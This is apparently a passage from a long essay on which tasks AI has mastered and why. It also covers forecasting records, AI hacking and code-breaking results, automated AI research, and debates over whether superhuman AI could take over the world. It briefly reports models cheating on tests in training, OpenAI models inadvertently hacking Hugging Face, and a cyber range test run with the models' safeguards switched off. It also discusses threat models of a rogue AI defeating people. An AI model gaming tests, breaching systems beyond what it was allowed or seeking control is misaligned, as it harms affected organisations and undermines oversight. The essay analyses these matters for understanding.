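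Anthropic was less optimistic by the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which practice on the test cases also failed to carry over. Teaching the model reasons worked better in those experiments, but developers still can't predict which lessons a model will apply in a new situation. A model that behaves well on every case they can check may not behave well on the cases they can't.

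## What the domains have in common and where they differ

Several features of a task might explain when machines mastered it, and whether its results can be checked is only one of them. The table compares one task from each of the seven groups, with go representing games other than chess, protein structure representing the biological tasks, and freelance projects representing paid work. A task tolerates errors if someone can easily discard or correct a mistake.

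| Task | Full information | Explicit rules | Exact simulator | Automatic check | Cheap retries | Large human record | Tolerates errors | Machines matched skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1997 |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2016 |
| Protein structure | Mostly | No | No | Yes, for known structures | Yes, for known structures | Yes | Mostly | 2020, for single proteins |
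| Conversation | No | No | No | Only of the next word | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2023 to 2025, depending on the test |
| City driving | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | About 2025, in mapped cities |
| Mathematical proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a checker | 2026 |
| Freelance projects | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Not yet |

The dates for conversation and driving are the most debatable. Waymo carried passengers without a driver near Phoenix in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. But conversation came first if judged by breadth, because chatbots could soon discuss almost any subject, while Waymo's cars still worked only in certain cities in late 2026.

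### Which feature fits the order

A simple way to test a feature is to take every pair of tasks where only one has the feature and count how often machines mastered that task first. The last column below shows how many of the possible orderings of the seven tasks would fit the feature at least as well as the actual order.

| Feature | Tasks that have it | Pairs in the right order | Orderings that fit as well |
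|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Chess, go, mathematics | 9 of 12 | 20% |
| Automatic check | The same, plus protein structure | 10 of 12 | 11% |
| Cheap retries | The same, plus protein structure and conversation | 9 of 10 | 10% |
| Large human record | All except freelance projects | 6 of 6 | 14% |

Seven tasks are too few to show which feature is the best predictor by counting correct pairs. Every feature scores fairly well, but none scores well enough to rule out luck. Even a perfect score for the human record means little, because only one task lacks one. Tolerance for error and easy retries apply to the same five tasks, so no ordering of the tasks could show which of the two predicts better. Changing how a single task is dated can also change a score. If driving counts as unmastered because the cars can't use most roads, formality gets 10 pairs right instead of 9.

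Conversational AI advanced faster than self-driving cars, the opposite of what formality alone would suggest, since traffic law gives driving more explicit rules than conversation has. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) listed both, along with housekeeping robots, among technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. Within two years, conversational AI had moved ahead of the other two. Language models could learn from trillions of words that people had already written, and users can ignore a bad answer. Recordings of driving are plentiful too, but they contain few of the rare situations in which people die.

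That comparison suggests that data and tolerance for error both matter, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Household robots help separate the two a little. Dropping a spoon matters far less than hitting a cyclist, so if only tolerance for error mattered, the robots would be ahead of self-driving cars. They are behind, probably because they need more dexterity and have far fewer recordings to learn from. Having full information seems to matter little, since machines beat professionals at poker, where opponents' cards are hidden, only a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go.

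Mathematics is the hardest case to explain if formality decides the order in which machines master domains. Its rules were as explicit in 1997 as in 2026, yet machines mastered it 29 years after chess. Progress became fast once developers could grade a language model's attempts automatically and train on the results. Automatic checking alone was not enough. Computers could already check fully formal proofs in the 1990s, but they lacked a program that could suggest steps worth checking.

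The feature that matters depends on the method. Karpathy's *Verifiability* argues that in the 1980s, the best clue to whether computers would take over a task was whether someone could specify the steps, as in typing or bookkeeping. For today's systems, it argues, the best clue is whether someone can verify the result. Chess passes both tests. Finding a deep proof passes only the second, because a computer can verify the proof but nobody can specify the steps for finding it. A summary of a Karpathy interview on MarketNews adds that it also matters which tasks developers choose to train on. Developers tend to choose checkable tasks, which makes it harder to separate the effect of checkability from the effect of their choice.

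The explanation that fits best is that machines master a task when developers can easily supply informative practice and have a method that can learn from it. Formal rules are one source of practice, and a huge archive of human work is another.

### Criteria written in advance

It is easy to find an explanation that fits results already known. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell took a bigger risk. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight features of tasks that suited machine learning:

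- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large digital data sets
- clear feedback and goals
- no long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense
- no need to explain the decision
- tolerance for error, with no need for provably correct solutions
- a subject that doesn't change quickly
- no need for dexterity or mobility

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria about data, feedback and dexterity have held up well. Their criterion about reasoning has not, since language models now combine long reasoning with broad background knowledge. The one about provable correctness has also failed, because machines have done some of their best work on proofs. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had warned that their list applied to the methods then dominant. The criteria that failed described weaknesses of those methods, while most of those that lasted concern where a program gets the data and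 feedback it learns from.

"What Can Machine Learning Do? Workforce Implications" argues that machine learning does poorly on tasks that need long chains of reasoning, but it makes an exception for chess and go because a computer can simulate both perfectly. For a similar reason, it expects some creative work to be automated where people can specify what a solution must do and candidates can be evaluated automatically. It also suggests that parts of sales might suit machines, because records of online chats show which replies lead to a purchase. Recent experiments on persuasion make that suggestion look perceptive.

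In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei offers a stronger rule, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is and a checker can grade many attempts quickly, with little noise and preferably on a scale instead of pass or fail. He adds that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or tests beforehand. This explains why the boundary moves, since a programming task becomes easier to train on when somebody writes good tests for it, although the task itself hasn't changed.

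Wei supports his rule by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he says that benchmarks without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers seldom measure uncheckable tasks, they may not notice when models improve at them. Part of the apparent gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks may therefore come from what researchers measure. Measurement can't explain the whole gap, because human judges found serious faults in the work that models did for freelance clients and for Epoch.

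### When several wins count for more than one

Deep Blue's search and chess knowledge were of little use elsewhere, so its victory was weak evidence about other tasks. AlphaGo also searched, but Google reported that its policy network could defeat the best existing go programs without searching. Most of the network's strength came from learning, which is useful in many domains. Language models rely on learning even more. In a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), Hinton said that it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever".

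The likelihood ratio shows why a general method matters. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance that machines will be competent at open tasks, such as running a shop, by a certain date. They think a new method will win in any given domain with probability 0.8 if that competence is coming and 0.5 if it isn't. One win then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which is weak evidence that the competence is coming.

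If the method then wins at four similar games, those wins add almost no evidence, because the first win made them likely under either hypothesis. For example, the probability of winning each game might now be 0.98 under one hypothesis and 0.95 under the other. Four wins in dissimilar domains would add more evidence, because each tests whether the method works somewhere new.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of open competence, starting from 20% |
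|---|---|---|
| One win | 1.6 | 29% |
| Five wins at similar games | 1.6 × (0.98 / 0.95)⁴ ≈ 1.8 | 31% |
| Five wins in unlike domains | 1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5 | 72% |
| The same five wins, then a failure in a sixth domain | 10.5 × (0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 4.2 | 51% |

These probabilities are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the different domains are independent tests. The domains aren't fully independent, since faster computers helped with all of them. The method also changed from one domain to another. AlphaFold needed a network designed for proteins, and Waymo needed detailed maps, so counting five wins for a single method called "neural networks" overstates the evidence.

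The language models of 2026 are a better example, because a single model has succeeded in several dissimilar domains. The last row shows how much a single failure could lower the estimate, so their failures count as well as their successes.

### How recent forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who writes about AI and had forecast fast progress, also scored his own forecasts.

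| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

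The biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict this progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict when an insight will come, and few people expected the Lean-checked proof that arrived in November 2026.

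Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They were therefore more mistaken about checkable tasks than about the wider economy, which fits the gap claim. Revenue does not fit this pattern, because customers' spending depends on far more than test scores.

Todd is generous to company leaders when he says that anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A project that takes 18 months instead of six could ruin a business that had planned around the promise.

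### Which predictions people remember

A different sample gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the 2025 mathematics Olympiad was correct. The four misses all came from people who expected too much too soon, and included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

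Both accounts can be accurate. The public hears about a dramatic promise more often than a cautious estimate from a forecasting panel, and remembers it longer if it fails. A complete list of mistaken predictions would include both overly pessimistic and overly optimistic ones. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites experts who wrongly dismissed flight and spaceflight, as well as AI's failed promises, including self-driving cars in both 1958 and 2016.

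Choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers avoids this problem. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters answered questions about AI and other risks, 38 of which had resolved by the time the organisers scored them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. This supports Todd's result, but the report's examples are scores on tests such as MATH and MMLU. Organisers need questions with clear answers, so forecasting tournaments also favour checkable tasks.

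Even a detailed forecast's score depends on how its predictions are averaged. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped write. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, or 75 per cent if they averaged individual predictions instead of categories. By July they had raised their main estimate to about 75 per cent, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent.

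Vague forecasts leave much more room for disagreement. Armstrong and colleagues split the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated 42 per cent of them true or weakly true. Reviews Kurzweil had commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Part of Wei's rule is even harder to score. It says AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and possible to solve, so a defender could explain any failure by calling the task impossible.

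Hindsight adds another bias, because a verdict depends on when it is written. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's early criticisms "astoundingly prescient", including his claim that computers could not deal with ambiguity in language. They thought he had pushed his conclusions too far, but he still looked largely right about language. Twelve years later, machines handle ambiguous sentences, so the same criticisms look much weaker. If household robots still struggle in 2036, the sceptics may look perceptive again.

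## Risks that need only checkable skills: hacking, code-breaking and AI research

The argument that AI succeeds only in formal or checkable domains is reassuring only about dangers that depend on other skills. Slow progress with household robots, for example, is little reason to worry less about hacking, which takes no dexterity and can be done entirely from a computer. The results of hacking, code-breaking and AI research can all be checked: whether an intruder got into a network, whether a key turned an intercepted message into readable text, and whether a change in training raised a model's test score.

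Winning at chess has no effect outside the game, but banks, hospitals and governments run on software and protect their messages with mathematics. A machine that is good only at checkable tasks could therefore do a lot of damage. This risk doesn't depend on whether a machine that can hack can also run a shop, so the no-evidence claim, even if true, doesn't rebut it. If the gap claim is right and machines master checkable tasks first, the problem is worse, because they will be able to break into a hospital's computers before they can do much of the messier work of getting the hospital running again.

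### Breaking into a simulated company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking skill on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range representing a small, weakly defended company. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range.

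Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it, with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none that anybody had put there on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

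| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent under the same conditions (0.78¹² is about 0.05).

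Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had done original security research that it had not seen before. AISI may be right about the models' ability, but a criminal using the public version against a company with alert staff would probably do worse than the models did in the test.

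OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, and AISI agreed that the results supported this rating. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The security company Irregular tested the earlier of the two models on a wider range of tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for avoiding detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. Zero Energy could not reveal this weakness because it had no defenders to hide from. The model also failed against fully hardened targets.

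### What happened on real networks

In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner. In August, an open letter from the technology industry predicted that AI attacks would become more numerous and more complicated in the months ahead (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The forecast was right about the number of attacks but has not yet proved right about their complexity. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were combining automated tools built for testing a company's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber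 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human ones. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, as Irregular's evasion score would suggest.

The public record of software flaws is a second source of evidence. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count found 48,150 in the whole of 2025. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the surge to searching for flaws with AI. Cornelißen also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

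Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit grows with the total. At 1.4 per cent, they would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222. The share would have to halve for the number to stay the same. In September Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100 per cent.

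British officials were also alarmed by the surge in discovered flaws. In early November they took it as evidence that AI was transforming hacking and warned that the change was accelerating, although experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Discovery also helps defenders, since a company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The project that maintains the Linux operating system's core had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

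The closed tests predicted real attacks fairly well when each test is compared with the right kind of target. In April a model could break into a small, weakly defended network. By autumn, attackers were using AI to break into organisations that had neglected basic precautions, such as removing a forgotten access key. The Zero Energy result is too recent to compare with real attacks. It suggests that better-defended organisations may be next, but expecting real break-ins to jump from none to nearly all, as the test results did between two generations of models, would be far too pessimistic.

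One reason is that a real attack includes open tasks. Attackers have to choose a victim, avoid notice and find a way to profit from what they steal, and a cyber range tests little of this. But attackers can fail often and still profit. Suppose an attempt costs $168, as in the AISI test, and fails against 98 per cent of real companies. Attackers would still break in regularly, at an average cost of $8,400 per success, which could be a bargain for a criminal demanding a large ransom.

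### Breaking codes

Many ciphers depend on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. RSA, one of the most widely used, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a larger number. Working out by hand which primes give 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The number in a 1024-bit RSA key has about 309 digits.

*Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, November 2026) reports that DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found the weaknesses in this older form of RSA after only weeks of research. One lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Current systems generally use longer keys, so the main danger is to old equipment still in use.

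Some advances in code-breaking are harder to check than a factorisation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. The other was an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

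The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. An attack that only saves time is harder to verify because it may still be much too slow to run. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, an attack a thousand times faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a trillion a second would still take about 10¹⁶ years. Experts have to check the reasoning instead, and even a proof in Lean helps only if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

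In a more serious announcement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Britain's cyber agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

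Nobody outside a small group can yet judge how bad the weaknesses are. Both companies have moved the switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously.

That switch also shows why a formal result can have messy consequences. Finding the weakness was a mathematical problem, but removing the old cryptography means locating it in payment terminals, medical devices and forgotten servers, and persuading their owners to spend money on a threat they can't see. An attacker can also record encrypted messages today and read them once a method exists. If the gap claim is right, AI will speed up the discovery of weaknesses more than the removal of the old cryptography.

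### How much AI research AI does

AI research is only partly checkable, but developers have good reason to automate the checkable parts. A researcher who changes a training method can run it and see whether the model's scores rise, and a programmer who tries to speed up the software can time it.

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes the figure in its title from an Anthropic securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and engineers were increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of writing line by line. The volume of code is easy to count but is a poor measure of progress, because a ten-line change to a training method may be worth more than thousands of lines of routine software. The increase therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's research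 became 45 times faster.

The second measure comes closer to research itself. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Those models might overrate work that resembles their own, so the true share could be well below 26 per cent. But a constant bias would not explain such a large rise in six months.

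Even an accurate 26 per cent would not make research 26 per cent faster. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it has become.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
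|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If people still have to do the last tenth of the work at the old speed, research can never go more than ten times faster, no matter how good the machines are at the rest.

Limited computing power could hold back automated AI research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even a thousand automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and a three-week training run would take just as long if an AI had designed it.

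Yet Kaplan also wrote that the growth in models' capabilities in recent years had come more from better algorithms than from more compute. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. More efficient methods let researchers do more with the chips they already have, including running more experiments. Compute therefore limits the pace of automated research but doesn't determine it alone, and nobody has published a measurement of how tight the limit is.

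### Whether automated research could open the other domains

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said after the Zero Energy result that models were improving faster because "AI is improving AI". Some people expect this to close the gap between checkable and open tasks. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI systems become good at AI research because much of it produces a score.
2. They discover better ways to train models, including ways to learn from less practice and to grade vaguer work.
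3. Models trained in these ways become competent at open tasks such as running a shop.

This argument can succeed even if the method claim is true. Shopkeeping may need a technique quite unlike those used to win at go or prove theorems, but machines that are good at AI research might discover it sooner than people would. The gap claim would then be true only temporarily.

Sceptics can reply that the most important parts of research can't be scored. A program can check whether a change raised a test result, but not whether the test was worth improving on. Large experiments are slow and expensive, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers can't try everything. Results also need interpretation. In Epoch's trial, GPT-6 Astra did a small piece of AI research and mistook the failures of its own badly designed experiment for a discovery.

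The second step is also somewhat circular. To find a training method that makes models better shopkeepers, an automated researcher needs a way to tell which models are better shopkeepers, and the lack of one is the original problem. If it optimises the scores it has, it may produce models that are even better at checkable tasks and little better at anything else. Kaplan gives a similar warning in his own post. OpenAI's leaders had suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, and he objected that this measure missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game.

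The history of language models weakens this reply. Developers had no automatic score for conversation, but next-word prediction, which is checkable, happened to teach most of it. Another such task may exist for running a shop or planning an experiment, and the partial transfer from mathematics to conversation gives some reason to look for one. But people took decades to find the first, and choosing where to look is the kind of decision Gowers thought models were still bad at.

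In AI research, as in mathematics, making many attempts may partly replace good judgement. This is practical for small experiments, which are cheap, but much less so for the largest training runs. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how often small experiments predict results at full scale. If they usually do, machines can make up for weak judgement by running many of them. Otherwise, compute and human judgement will continue to limit progress.

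Automation could make AI more dangerous even if it never gets past that bottleneck, because capability research is easier to score than safety research. A developer can measure within hours whether a new method improves a model's programming, but it is much harder to measure whether the model will behave well in a situation nobody has tested. Models have also already learned to cheat on tests in training. Automated researchers guided by the available scores would therefore tend to improve capabilities faster than safety, unless developers give safety more of the computing power and remaining human attention.

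## Whether superhuman problem-solving gives power over the world

An AI system far better than people at hacking, mathematics and AI research could do great harm, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to take control of a country. Some people who fully expect machines to solve hard problems doubt that this ability would give the machines much power. Their reasons resemble Dreyfus's, but they are about business and politics instead of everyday life.

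### Three reasons for doubt

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that long-term strategy is unlike chess. They expected AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, so its later successes in those fields don't count against them. They distinguished short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as planning a company's next decade. Engineers can evaluate a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can be confident about a strategy until it has played out. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

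1. A rogue AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who have powerful AI tools of their own, not people alone.
2. The further ahead a plan reaches, the less extra intelligence improves it, because the world becomes too unpredictable.
3. Developers can build those tools with only short-term goals and lose little of their usefulness.
4. A rogue AI would therefore have no decisive advantage.

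Barak and Edelman imagined two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expected AI engineers to be much better than human ones, but an AI chief executive to be only slightly better than a person, if at all.

They supported this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. If long-term leadership depended mainly on quick information processing, Barak and Edelman would have expected leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent. But the figures don't show that extra intelligence is useless to a leader, because companies may accept less of it in exchange for charisma, a trade-off that an AI system might not have to make.

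One of their footnotes also weakens their first premise. Teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone, but engines became so strong that the human partners presumably no longer helped. Pairing people with AI tools therefore protects people only while they still contribute something.

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gave a more mathematical reason. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reasoned from chaos, the property of some systems that makes small uncertainties grow exponentially:

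1. An elaborate plan depends on predicting how the world will respond.
2. Nobody can predict a chaotic system for long, however intelligent they are.
3. The weather is chaotic, and some human behaviour probably is too.
4. Even unlimited intelligence therefore has a ceiling at some of the tasks that matter for power.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it bounces off a disk:

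uncertainty after n bounces = initial uncertainty × 5ⁿ

An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a disk, after 12 bounces. A player who could measure the ball's position only to a thousandth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about six bounces, so measuring ten thousand times more precisely gains only six more.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about power doesn't easily follow from it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply posted on LessWrong, points out that the same reasoning would seem to show that people can't plan either, and that people can often control what they can't predict. For instance, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a good planner chooses plans that don't depend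 on unpredictable things. For example, a general who can't forecast next month's weather can pack for both sun and rain.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts much of this. It says chaos rules out the scenario in which a machine makes one odd remark that sets off a chain of events ending in catastrophe. But it also calls it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It suggests that chaos in the brain would make people harder to manipulate, because a machine couldn't simulate someone's exact response. In the persuasion experiments of 2026, however, AI beat champion debaters mainly by supplying more facts, which shows that a machine doesn't need such a simulation to persuade people.

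Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is about institutions. They separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how much it can change in the world:

1. A system's power depends on what people let it do, as well as on its skill.
2. Where mistakes are costly, institutions and regulators adopt AI decades after it becomes technically able to do the work.
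3. People can therefore keep AI under control as a tool, without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

The first premise is right, and Waymo's slow expansion from city to city fits the second. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a machine that breaks into a network, because the machine can act without the owner's permission. AI companies have also been quick to adopt their own products. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for example.

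### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

Yudkowsky had long argued, against the economist Robin Hanson, that one AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the new go program as evidence for his view. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after three days of self-play, without using the knowledge of go that people had built up over centuries. In about two years, go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person. A simpler design had produced this jump, without any program rewriting itself.

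Yudkowsky conceded that go is a closed system that allows self-play. An opponent could still say that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast machine would need a long time to learn. Yudkowsky wanted sceptics to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world's safety would depend on it.

Hanson replied that computer scientists had been inventing simple tools with superhuman abilities for decades, such as list-sorting methods, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought broad competence would need complicated combinations of many tools, which might take centuries at past rates of progress. In *How different AGI software*, an earlier response to AlphaGo, he had argued that single innovations seldom produce big jumps and that most gains come from many small innovations.

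Language models have since provided better evidence than a go program could. Their basic design is fairly simple and their abilities are very broad, so Yudkowsky was closer to right about how much complexity machines would need, and an estimate of centuries now looks far too long. But the models learned from trillions of words that people had written. Human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not need, turned out to be essential outside go, as Hanson's view would suggest. Nor has any project left the others far behind. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in current cryptography and announced them together.

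### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Many people ask how a machine in a data centre could defeat humanity, and find every proposed plan far-fetched. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer with a chess analogy in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They can't predict which moves the chess engine Stockfish would play against them, because they would have to be at least as good as Stockfish, but they can easily predict that it would win.

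This is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed plan. It doesn't establish that the machine would win, because our confidence in Stockfish comes from the huge number of games that engines have won from equal positions. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between AI systems and governments, and those contests would not start from equal positions. The analogy therefore needs a test in which the stronger player starts at a disadvantage.

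### Chess at odds

Chess players have such a test, called playing at odds, in which the stronger player starts without some of the pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried it against Stockfish. He is an amateur who put his chance of winning an even game at about one in a million. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won about nine games in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games, and without a rook, it won or drew about 50 games before he won one. He concluded that there is always some disadvantage too large for intelligence to overcome.

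Readers of the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Stockfish assumes that the other player will find the best reply, so it seldom sets traps that only a weaker player would fall into. Several people working independently of the Leela Chess Zero project have since adapted its engine, Leela, for odds games, with very different results.

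| Missing from Leela's side | Time for each player | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmasters and international masters | Only one, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 |
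| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| Knight | A long game | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Benjamin won the match |

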